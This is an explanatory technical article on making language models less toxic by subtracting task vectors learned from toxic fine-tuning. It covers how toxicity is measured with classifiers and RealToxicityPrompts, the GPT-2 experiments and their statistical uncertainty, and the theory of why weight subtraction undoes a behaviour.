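# Removing toxic content from language models with task vectors and LoRA adapters

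## Toxic text from language models and how it is measured

Detoxifying a language model means making it produce insults, slurs, threats and other abusive text less often. Everything else about the model, including its grammar and knowledge of chemistry, should stay the same.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its input at each stage of the calculation. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on toxicity, has more than a hundred million weights.

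A developer trains a language model on a large body of text, usually from the web, by adjusting the model's weights step by step so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this training from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific collection. It makes text like that collection more probable, so fine-tuning on abuse makes abuse more probable. Weight changes can also make abuse rarer, and they can be applied as a task vector or a small LoRA adapter.

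### Toxic degeneration

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "toxic degeneration" to a model's production of toxic text, which can happen even when the prompt isn't toxic. This text can be fluent. Elsewhere in the field, "degeneration" usually refers to text that loops, rambles or becomes incoherent, and *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) uses "degenerated" for broken outputs of that kind.

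To measure how often language models produce toxic text, Gehman and colleagues built a dataset, also called RealToxicityPrompts. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and used the first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens, as a prompt. Each model then generated 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many weights, did no better on the harmless prompts, at 50%.

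The most likely cause of toxic output is the training text, because a model that predicts abusive text well has to give it some probability. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, and used a blocklist to keep out offensive forums. Gehman and colleagues nevertheless found that 4.3% of the documents scored as toxic. At least 40,000 documents in the training set had appeared on the quarantined forum r/The_Donald, and another 4,000 on the banned forum r/WhiteRights.

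Language models can produce toxic text even from harmless prompts, because many toxic sentences begin harmlessly. In RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity of a sentence's first half has almost no correlation with that of its second half (r = −0.08), so usually only one half is toxic. The harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Speech is likely to follow an opening quotation mark, and the speech quoted on web pages is sometimes abusive. The prompt can even affect toxicity more than the style of the training text does. Without a prompt, the model CTRL, in a setting that imitates Wikipedia, wrote much less toxic text than GPT-2, but the difference nearly disappeared when both were given harmless prompts.

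### Human ratings and automatic classifiers

Twenty-five continuations for each of 100,000 prompts make 2.5 million texts per model, too many for people to read. A classifier trained on human ratings scores them instead.

Many of those ratings come from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The commenting platform released its archive when it closed, and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had crowd workers label it. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), raters label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Borkan and colleagues count 8% of the 1.8 million comments as toxic.

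According to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, a comment's toxicity score is the fraction of raters who labelled it toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore means that seven in ten raters found the comment toxic, not that it is 70% as bad as the worst comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports ten raters per comment, while VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* reports three to ten, with many more for some comments. The number matters at high cut-offs because, with three raters, a comment scores above 0.8 only if all three label it toxic. Raters also did not see the comment being replied to, so they judged sarcastic replies without that context.

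Detoxify is an open-source family of classifiers from the company Unitary. Its "unbiased" version was trained on Civil Comments, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *unbiased toxic roberta*. Anyone can download it and repeat an old measurement with the same version. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the developers concede that even the unbiased version will probably rate a comment containing insults or profanity as toxic, whatever the author's tone. They report in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a score of 99.7%, and they also expect Detoxify to miss kinds of toxic language that were absent from its training data. So a language model that only stops swearing can look much better on Detoxify than it is. A detoxification experiment that takes its toxic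 training text from Civil Comments and its scores from the unbiased Detoxify also relies on the same raters for both.

Perspective, the other common classifier, is a free service that Jigsaw has offered since 2017. It gives a text a score between 0 and 1. Its best-measured error concerns identity words. Borkan and colleagues tested how often a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" scored lower than a toxic sentence about something else. With Perspective's first version, this happened 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. After Jigsaw added harmless training examples, the figure rose to 91% by the sixth version, though the improvement was much smaller on real comments of all lengths. Such an error may arise because raters in Civil Comments found 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality toxic, against 8% of all comments, and a classifier trained on such data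 can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. A language model that simply stopped mentioning gay people would then appear less toxic.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects other errors from a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Perspective too readily flags African-American English and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It misses implicit hate, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. Its scores also vary by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective agrees with people somewhat less on machine-written text, which matters most for detoxification, than on human-written text. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs.

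Researchers also disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates its model's output. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set in which half the texts are toxic, which is unlike any real collection. Their argument is stronger, and the two readings can give very different probabilities. On the balanced set, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a text is toxic are 4 to 1. In a collection where only 5% of texts are toxic, Bayes' rule reduces those odds to 4 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.21, a probability of about 17%. The scores still rank texts roughly by toxicity, which is enough to compare two models at the same threshold.

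### Rates and worst cases

A toxicity score applies to a single text, so the simplest measure for a whole model is its toxicity rate, the share of its generated texts whose score passes a set threshold. Gehman and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, but detoxification experiments often use 0.8. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 Large generate 1,000 continuations of the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with Detoxify. The unedited model's toxicity rate was 4.8%.

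Expected maximum toxicity measures the worst case instead. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researcher averages the highest score from each set over all the prompts. GPT-2 gets 0.51 on harmless prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues also report the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25. The 48% figure for GPT-2 is a toxicity probability.

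That 48% is closer to a rate of 4.8% than it looks, because it is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. If each continuation is toxic with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, which reaches 48% when p is only about 2.6%. The true average is somewhat higher because prompts differ in how risky they are. Halving p lowers the 48% only to 28%. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of draws. With no prompt, GPT-2 scores 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Still, *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a much larger model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be very problematic for an application.

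All of these figures can change when the classifier changes, and Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts classified as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of outputs from UDDIA, a recent detoxification method, from 33.2% to 23.6%. On HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, it moved OpenAI's text-curie-001 from 35th place to 23rd. A new method compared against its rivals' old scores can therefore appear better only because the classifier has changed.

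Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text at the same time, but this will soon be impossible. According to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* website, the service ends on December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference, but those scores cannot be used to grade a new model's output.

### Perplexity

Toxicity scores are no help in noticing that a model has broken. A model that writes nothing but commas has a toxicity rate of zero. Researchers therefore report perplexity as well, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

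perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the ones before it. Take a text of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their negative logs are log 2, 2 log 2, 3 log 2 and 2 log 2, which add up to 8 log 2. The average is 2 log 2, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 4. The model therefore does as well on this text as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. A single badly predicted token can raise the perplexity a lot. If the third probability were one in a million instead of 1/8, it would be about 75.

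Detoxification studies use perplexity in two ways, to measure different things. One is reference perplexity, which measures how well the edited model still predicts ordinary human writing. Ilharco and colleagues compute it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the unedited GPT-2 gets 16.4 in its large version and 25.2 in its small one. Because people wrote the test text, reference perplexity doesn't directly show what the edited model writes when it continues its own output.

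Generation perplexity measures how well a separate model predicts the edited model's output, as a test of whether that output reads like normal text. Li and colleagues use a multilingual model, mT5-XL, as the scorer. They report the median because some outputs, including some from unedited models, were so garbled that their extreme perplexities would have distorted an average. A model can also get a low generation perplexity by repeating one bland sentence, because such text is very easy to predict.

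The two kinds of perplexity are not comparable, even when the numbers are close. GPT-2's 16.4 on Wikipedia measures how well GPT-2 predicts text written by people. Li and colleagues report 18.74 for the multilingual model mGPT before any detoxification, which measures how well a different model, mT5-XL, predicts the continuations mGPT writes.

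## Task vectors and the first detoxification experiment

Fine-tuning a language model on abusive text changes its weights in ways that make it more abusive. Ilharco and colleagues measure how much each weight changed, then shift the original model's weights in the opposite direction. When they did this to GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic continuations for one prompt fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

### The definition

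Write θ_pre for the list of a model's weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the list after it. The task vector τ is the difference between them, weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Fine-tuning moves the weights in many small steps, and τ is the sum of all of them. The word "task" is loose here. Ilharco and colleagues use it for classifying photographs as well as for writing toxic comments, and a task vector from toxic text is a toxic vector. To subtract it from the original model, they compute

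θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

where the scaling coefficient λ sets how far the weights move. Take a model with only four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_pre | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| θ_ft | 0.58 | −1.20 | 0.74 | 2.02 |
| τ | 0.08 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| θ_new with λ = 0.5 | 0.46 | −1.20 | 0.83 | 1.99 |

Fine-tuning raised the first weight by 0.08, so subtracting τ with λ = 0.5 lowers its original value by 0.04. The second weight didn't change during fine-tuning, so subtraction leaves it the same. The third fell during fine-tuning, so subtraction raises it. With λ = 1, the edited model would be as far from the original as the toxic model is, but in the opposite direction. Adding τ with λ = 1 would give back the toxic model.

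Only the toxic model requires training. After that, trying another λ takes one subtraction and a round of tests. The edited model has as many weights as the original, so it generates text just as fast. Some other detoxification methods are much slower. PPLM, for example, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal state during generation. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per text with PPLM, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

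The two models in the subtraction must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. They should also share a starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of methods for combining models' weights, explains this through the order of a network's hidden units, the small functions computed inside each layer. Suppose one network computes 3·f(2x) + 5·f(7x) and another computes 5·f(7x) + 3·f(2x). Their outputs are identical, but their inner weights are (2, 7) and (7, 2), so subtracting the first from the second gives a "task vector" of (5, −5) even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Networks trained separately usually have their units in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning starts from an existing network and tends to keep each unit in its role, so the difference reflects what the model learned.

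### The other "task vectors"

"Task vector" has a second meaning in research on language models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow".

Hendel and colleagues looked for the rule in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and copied the activations at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on a new question with no examples and overwrote the activations at the arrow with the copy. Across 18 simple tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it had with the examples. Without the examples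 or the copied activations, it reached only 10–20%.

They call the copied activations a task vector too. In a footnote, they credit the term to Ilharco and colleagues and acknowledge that they are giving it a second meaning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar finding under a different name, with vectors drawn from a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Later work, including *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), also calls the activations task vectors, so a search for the term now finds both meanings.

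An activation vector for LLaMA 7B, one of the models Hendel and colleagues used, has 4,096 numbers and must be inserted each time the model runs. A weight task vector for the same model has about seven billion numbers, and subtracting it changes the model permanently. Below, "task vector" means the difference in weights.

### Making GPT-2 less toxic

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments from Civil Comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001, which keeps each training step small. They then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the toxic vector.

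They then had to choose λ. If it is too small, the model barely changes, but if it is too large, the model starts to lose its ability to write English. They tried a grid of values from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that left the model's perplexity on WikiText-103 within 0.5 points of the original. WikiText-103 was therefore their control task and also limited how strong the edit could be, so the perplexity result partly reflects how they chose λ.

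To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial" from each model and scored them with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The prompt contains no abuse but encourages abusive continuations. They counted a continuation as toxic if its score exceeded 0.8. The 0.8 cut-off for the training comments applied to the raters' votes, whereas this one applies to the classifier's output.

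With this prompt, the edit reduced the share of GPT-2 Large's outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 16.4 to 16.9.

In a sample of 1,000 texts, 0.8% is eight texts, and another 1,000 from the same model could easily contain five or twelve. The usual standard error for a proportion p in N texts is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 0.28 percentage points here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals based on this formula are unreliable in small samples and shrink to zero width as the proportion approaches 0. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. At the 95% level, it contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. This interval runs from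 0.4% to 1.6% for eight texts in 1,000, and from 3.6% to 6.3% for the original model's 48.

The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a very poor explanation for the fall. The size of the fall is much less certain. A standard approximation for the ratio of two proportions gives a range of about threefold to thirteenfold for the reduction.

These intervals also account only for random variation in the model's sampling. All 1,000 texts continue the same seven-word prompt, so generating more would make the estimate for that prompt more precise but provide no information about other prompts. The intervals don't account for Detoxify's errors or for how much the toxic vector would change if someone repeated the fine-tuning.

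### Smaller models and a second attempt

Ilharco and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Small, and the effect got weaker as the models got smaller. The intervals in the table are calculated from their rates and the standard error for a difference between two samples of 1,000.

| Model | Toxicity rate before | Toxicity rate after | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
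|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.8% | 4.0 (2.6 to 5.4) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) |

The interval for GPT-2 Small includes zero, so subtraction may have had no effect on it. The rule for choosing λ could be part of the reason. It is stricter for the smaller model, because half a point is a smaller proportion of GPT-2 Small's perplexity of 25.2 than of GPT-2 Large's 16.4. Toxicity may also be harder to separate from everything else in a model with fewer weights. Three models from one family are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

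Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, repeated the GPT-2 Large experiment as a baseline for their own method. They also trained on Civil Comments with scores above 0.8 and generated 1,000 texts per model. Their unedited model had a toxicity rate of 5.8%. Fine-tuning it on toxic comments raised the rate to 50.2%, while subtracting the toxic vector from it with λ = 0.5 lowered the rate to 2.0%. The average toxicity score was 0.10 for the unedited model, 0.59 for the toxic model and 0.04 for the edited one.

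Subtraction also worked for a second group, though less well. Their reduction in toxicity was about threefold, at the bottom of the range that sampling error allows for the original sixfold result. Together, the two experiments suggest a three- to sixfold reduction on GPT-2 Large, so it would be misleading to treat "six times less toxic" as a property of the method.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on toxic comments hardly affected their model's predictions of Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 16.44 to 16.46. Moving half as far from the original weights in the opposite direction raised it to 16.94, so removing toxicity can harm a model's other predictions more than adding it does.

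### What the baselines rule out

Toxicity could fall after subtraction for reasons other than the direction of the toxic vector, so Ilharco and colleagues compared their edit with three alternatives on GPT-2 Large.

One comparison was with a random vector. In their experiments on image models, they describe building it by drawing random numbers and scaling them so that each layer is as long as the same layer of the task vector. If any change of that size made GPT-2 less toxic, perhaps by making it vaguer, the random vector would have worked too. It had no effect on toxicity or perplexity.

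This shows that the direction matters, but it is an easy test to pass. GPT-2 Large has about 774 million weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, with a typical cosine of about 1/√774,000,000, or 0.00004. A random vector therefore includes almost none of the change that fine-tuning makes, whether or not that change is related to toxicity. A vector from fine-tuning on harmless comments would be a harder test, because it would include whatever the model learns from reader comments in general. Subtracting it would show how much of the effect is related to toxicity.

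Gradient ascent is the most direct way to make a model forget. Normal training lowers the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the training text. Gradient ascent reverses each step, so the toxic comments become less probable. But −log p has no upper limit as p approaches zero, so training can keep raising the loss indefinitely. Toxic comments also consist largely of ordinary English words, so pushing their probability down without limit soon makes ordinary English improbable too.

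The model's perplexity on WikiText-103 rose above 10¹⁰, which is too high for the toxicity of its output to matter. That is at least about 200,000 times the perplexity of guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would be 50,257.

The result rules out gradient ascent as Ilharco and colleagues ran it, but probably not gradient ascent in general. They held subtraction to a limit of half a point of perplexity, and clearly did not hold gradient ascent to the same limit. Stopping gradient ascent after a few steps, or multiplying its weight change by a small λ, might produce a usable model. Subtraction is still easier to apply partially, because it starts from a finished vector of fixed length.

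The most serious alternative was to fine-tune GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, meaning those in Civil Comments with toxicity scores below 0.2. Earlier results suggested this would work. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 48% to 23%, one of the best results among the methods they tried.

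In the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the toxicity rate to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtraction did better on both, with 0.8% and 16.9. But the difference in toxicity is only ten texts in 1,000, and its 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 2.0 percentage points. The perplexity comparison is also a little unfair to fine-tuning, because 17.2 is over the half-point limit and a shorter round of training might have stayed under it. Subtraction probably does at least as well as fine-tuning here and plausibly does better, but a difference of ten texts on one prompt is weak evidence that it does.

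Even so, training GPT-2 on clean comments wasn't the best method, which rules out the simpler explanation that the main result came only from making the model write more like a polite commenter. A model can apparently learn as much about avoiding abuse from abusive comments as from clean ones.

In the image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction worked worst on tasks where fine-tuning had improved the model only slightly. They suspect that the task vector then gives no clear direction for improving at the task, so reversing it gives no clear direction for getting worse. By this standard, toxicity in GPT-2 is a favourable case, since fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate almost ninefold in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Subtraction might do less for a model that already wrote abuse most of the time, because toxic fine-tuning could not raise its toxicity rate as much.

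### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Because a single prompt is a narrow test, Ilharco and colleagues also used RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt, scored them with Perspective and reported expected maximum toxicity for a range of λ values. This also added a classifier trained on different data. Detoxify's unbiased version was trained on Civil Comments, the source of the toxic training text, while Perspective, according to Gehman and colleagues, was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

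They tested a random sample of the prompts and a "challenging" subset of about 1,200. Subtraction reduced expected maximum toxicity on both, so the effect isn't limited to one sentence or one classifier. But they still see much room for improvement, especially on the challenging prompts.

The challenging subset matches a group of 1,225 prompts that Gehman and colleagues had identified, for which each of five unedited models, including GPT-2, produced at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of the prompts are toxic themselves. Looking at the worst of 25 texts makes the test harder still. On the original prompt, the toxicity rate fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Assuming that the texts are independent, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would fall from 71% to 18%. If a worse prompt produced toxic text 20% of the time, a sixfold reduction would lower that rate to 3.3%, but the chance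 of at least one toxic text in 25 would fall only from over 99% to 57%.

Later researchers have kept the division between challenging and other prompts but used larger models. *Reveal and Release* (2025) uses this division with the instruction-tuned models LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its method alternates between subtracting weights learned from unwanted text and adding weights learned from text of the quality the model should keep. This reduces toxicity over successive steps while maintaining perplexity.

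## Why subtracting a vector can undo a behaviour

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on toxic comments moves its weights from θ_pre to θ_pre + τ. Subtraction moves them to the other side of θ_pre, where no training step ever went. Nothing guarantees that the model writes less abuse there. The argument that it should has four premises:

1. The toxic vector τ points towards toxicity, and not merely towards the style of online comments.
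2. The model responds roughly linearly as its weights move along τ, including on the far side of the starting point.
3. The model's performance on other text barely depends on where its weights are along τ.
4. A model that predicts toxic comments worse also writes fewer of them.

### The loss along the line

Write θ for the original weights and L for the loss on some body of text, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. For small λ, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after subtraction:

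L(θ − λτ) ≈ L(θ) − λ g·τ + ½ λ² τᵀHτ

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so g·τ is the slope in the direction of τ. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and τᵀHτ is the curvature along τ, meaning how fast that slope changes.

On toxic text, g·τ should be negative, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The minus sign in front of it makes the first-order term positive, so to first order, subtracting τ raises the loss. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) work out the simplest case exactly in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. One training step on the whole dataset with learning rate η gives τ = −ηg. The first-order term becomes λη‖g‖², which can't be negative, and subtracting τ amounts to one step of gradient ascent.

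Further steps add a correction of order η². In image models, Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first, so a task vector from several epochs still points mostly downhill from the starting weights. They concede that the result isn't exact for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. Ilharco and colleagues used AdamW, which also does this, on batches of 32 comments.

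Subtracting a task vector resembles gradient ascent, but the vector's length stays limited because it adds up steps taken while training on toxic comments, and the slope flattens out as that training succeeds. The repeated gradient ascent that ruined GPT-2 computes a new gradient after every step, and the slope doesn't flatten out as the toxic comments become less probable.

The loss on ordinary text has its own slope and curvature. If the original model is near a minimum of that loss, the slope is close to zero in every direction, leaving only the λ² term. Doubling λ then quadruples the increase in loss on ordinary text but only doubles the first-order effect on toxic text.

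As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that g·τ is −0.6 on toxic text and 0 on ordinary text, and that the curvature is 0.6 on toxic text and 0.12 on ordinary text. The loss then rises by 0.6λ + 0.3λ² on toxic text and by 0.06λ² on ordinary text.

| λ | Rise in loss, toxic text | Rise in loss, ordinary text | Ratio | Perplexity on ordinary text, from 16.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.169 | 0.004 | 45 | 16.5 |
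| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.015 | 25 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 15 | 17.4 |
| 2 | 2.400 | 0.240 | 10 | 20.8 |

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a result close to this pattern in image models. It transfers an edit computed on one model to another and then varies the edit's strength, λ. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 cut the accuracy lost on two control tasks by about a factor of four, from 4.5 to 1.0 points and from 6.7 to 1.7 points. The drop on the unwanted task shrank much less, from 35.2 to 23.0 points. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on all three tasks fell at about the same rate. The match is only suggestive, because the experiment used a transferred edit rather than plain subtraction and measured accuracy rather than loss.

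GPT-2 fits the quadratic pattern less well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding the whole toxic vector to GPT-2 Large raised its Wikipedia perplexity by only 0.02 points, while subtracting half of the vector raised it by 0.5. If the increase in log perplexity were purely quadratic, it would have been four times as large for adding the whole vector as for subtracting half, but it was only about a twenty-fifth as large.

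Fitting the expansion to these two results gives a slope of about −0.04 and a curvature of about 0.08. At λ = 0.5, the slope accounts for two-thirds of the increase in loss. Two measurements can't test the quadratic form, but they suggest that GPT-2 is not at a minimum of the loss on Wikipedia text. This is plausible because OpenAI trained it to predict web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

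### The far side of the starting point

Subtraction can raise the loss on toxic text even if the model isn't linear. It is enough for the loss to be convex along the line, which means that its graph never bends downwards. The original weights lie between the edited weights and the toxic ones, and a convex graph can't rise above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It follows that

L(θ − λτ) ≥ L(θ) + λ[L(θ) − L(θ + τ)]

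The bracketed term is how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on toxic text. With λ = 1, subtracting the vector therefore raises that loss by at least the same amount. In the illustration, fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.3, so subtracting half the vector must raise it by at least 0.15. The actual rise is 0.375.

Most of the evidence about the shape of the loss comes from weights that lie between those of two trained models. Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier findings that performance improves steadily along the straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Song and Zheng describe how models fine-tuned from the same starting point can usually be averaged without a large rise in loss, and they give an upper bound on that rise, which grows with the squared distance between the two models. Subtraction moves the weights outside this range, so only experiments with subtraction can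 test how the loss behaves there.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested linearity with CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. They replaced each model f with its linear approximation around the original weights:

f_lin(x; θ + τ) = f(x; θ) + τ·∇f(x; θ)

With the same task vector, f and f_lin perform differently, so ordinary fine-tuning must take CLIP out of its linear range. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the vectors for eight image tasks to the smallest model, average accuracy was 71.4% with the real network, f, and 57.1% with the approximation, f_lin.

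For subtraction, though, the approximation worked better. For the smallest model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten from 48.4% to 24.0% in the real network and to 14.8% in the approximation. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, was about 60% in both. So the nonlinear part of the response helps CLIP learn a task but makes the task harder to remove by subtraction.

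Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then trained the linear approximation itself, a method called tangent-space fine-tuning. Subtracting the resulting vectors lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 10.9%, at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. In the largest CLIP model, accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell to 7.9%, against 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the edited model is the linear approximation rather than the original network. According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), training it can also double memory use and take two to three times as long.

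### Fine-tuning gains and forgetting

The convexity bound predicts that subtraction will do more where fine-tuning did more, which fits the tendency Ilharco and colleagues noticed in their image tasks. Fine-tuning the largest CLIP model on photographs of house numbers raised its accuracy from 58.6% to 98.0%, and subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered it to 6.7%. On a scene-recognition task, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 68.3% to 82.4%, and subtraction lowered it to 50.8%.

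They conclude that a behaviour which the model already shows strongly is harder to subtract, because fine-tuning has little left to add.

The tendency is loose. The reported results for each task give a correlation between gain and drop of about 0.54 for the smallest CLIP model and 0.25 for the largest. The largest model already classified handwritten digits with 76.4% accuracy, yet subtraction lowered that to 2.7%, the biggest drop of all.

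The three sizes of GPT-2 don't follow it either. Toxic fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate most in GPT-2 Small, to 62.9%, yet subtraction helped that model least. A likely reason is that the half-point limit on perplexity forced a smaller λ for GPT-2 Small. Toxic fine-tuning raised its Wikipedia perplexity by 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-2 Large, so the smaller model's toxic vector seems to involve much more of what the model uses for ordinary text.

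For behaviours that a model already shows strongly, Ilharco and colleagues suggest running gradient ascent and adding a scaled-down version of the resulting weight change. On image models, this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and control accuracy than subtraction did.

### Weight disentanglement

Subtraction is harmless elsewhere if the model's output on other inputs stays the same while its weights move along τ. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the general form of this property weight disentanglement. Give each task t its own vector τ_t and its own set of inputs D_t, with no overlap between the sets. The model is disentangled if

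f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ + α_tτ_t) for every x in D_t

and if the output for inputs outside all the sets is still f(x; θ). The coefficients α can be negative, which covers subtraction. The definition only rules out interference between tasks. A disentangled model could still do just as well on the unwanted task after subtraction.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured interference by counting how often adding a second task's vector changed CLIP's predictions on the first task. The predictions rarely changed near the original weights, but interference grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. The low interference seems to come from pre-training, the long initial training on general data. Image networks that started from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy after separate fine-tuning on each task, but adding their task vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as guessing.

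The requirement that the input sets don't overlap suits satellite images and traffic signs much better than language. Toxic and ordinary sentences share most of their words and often begin identically. A detoxified model should give abusive continuations less probability after a harmless prompt, so its output has to change on an input that also belongs to ordinary text. Perfect disentanglement between toxic and harmless inputs would rule out that change.

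Liu and colleagues propose that disentanglement arises when a model uses separate internal features for two tasks, so that each task's vector changes only features that the other task ignores. They prove that this separation is sufficient if the model responds linearly, because the interference from vector τ_j on an input x is then τ_j·∇f(x; θ), which separate features make zero. They accept that such separation is an ideal that rarely holds in practice.

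Their remedy is a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular. With the smallest CLIP model, the penalty reduced accuracy on the unwanted tasks after subtraction from 25.1% to 18.6%, without reducing accuracy on ImageNet. It barely helped with tangent-space fine-tuning, where accuracy on the unwanted tasks was 11.5% without it and 11.4% with it. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses a penalty based on curvature instead, though its main result concerns adding vectors.

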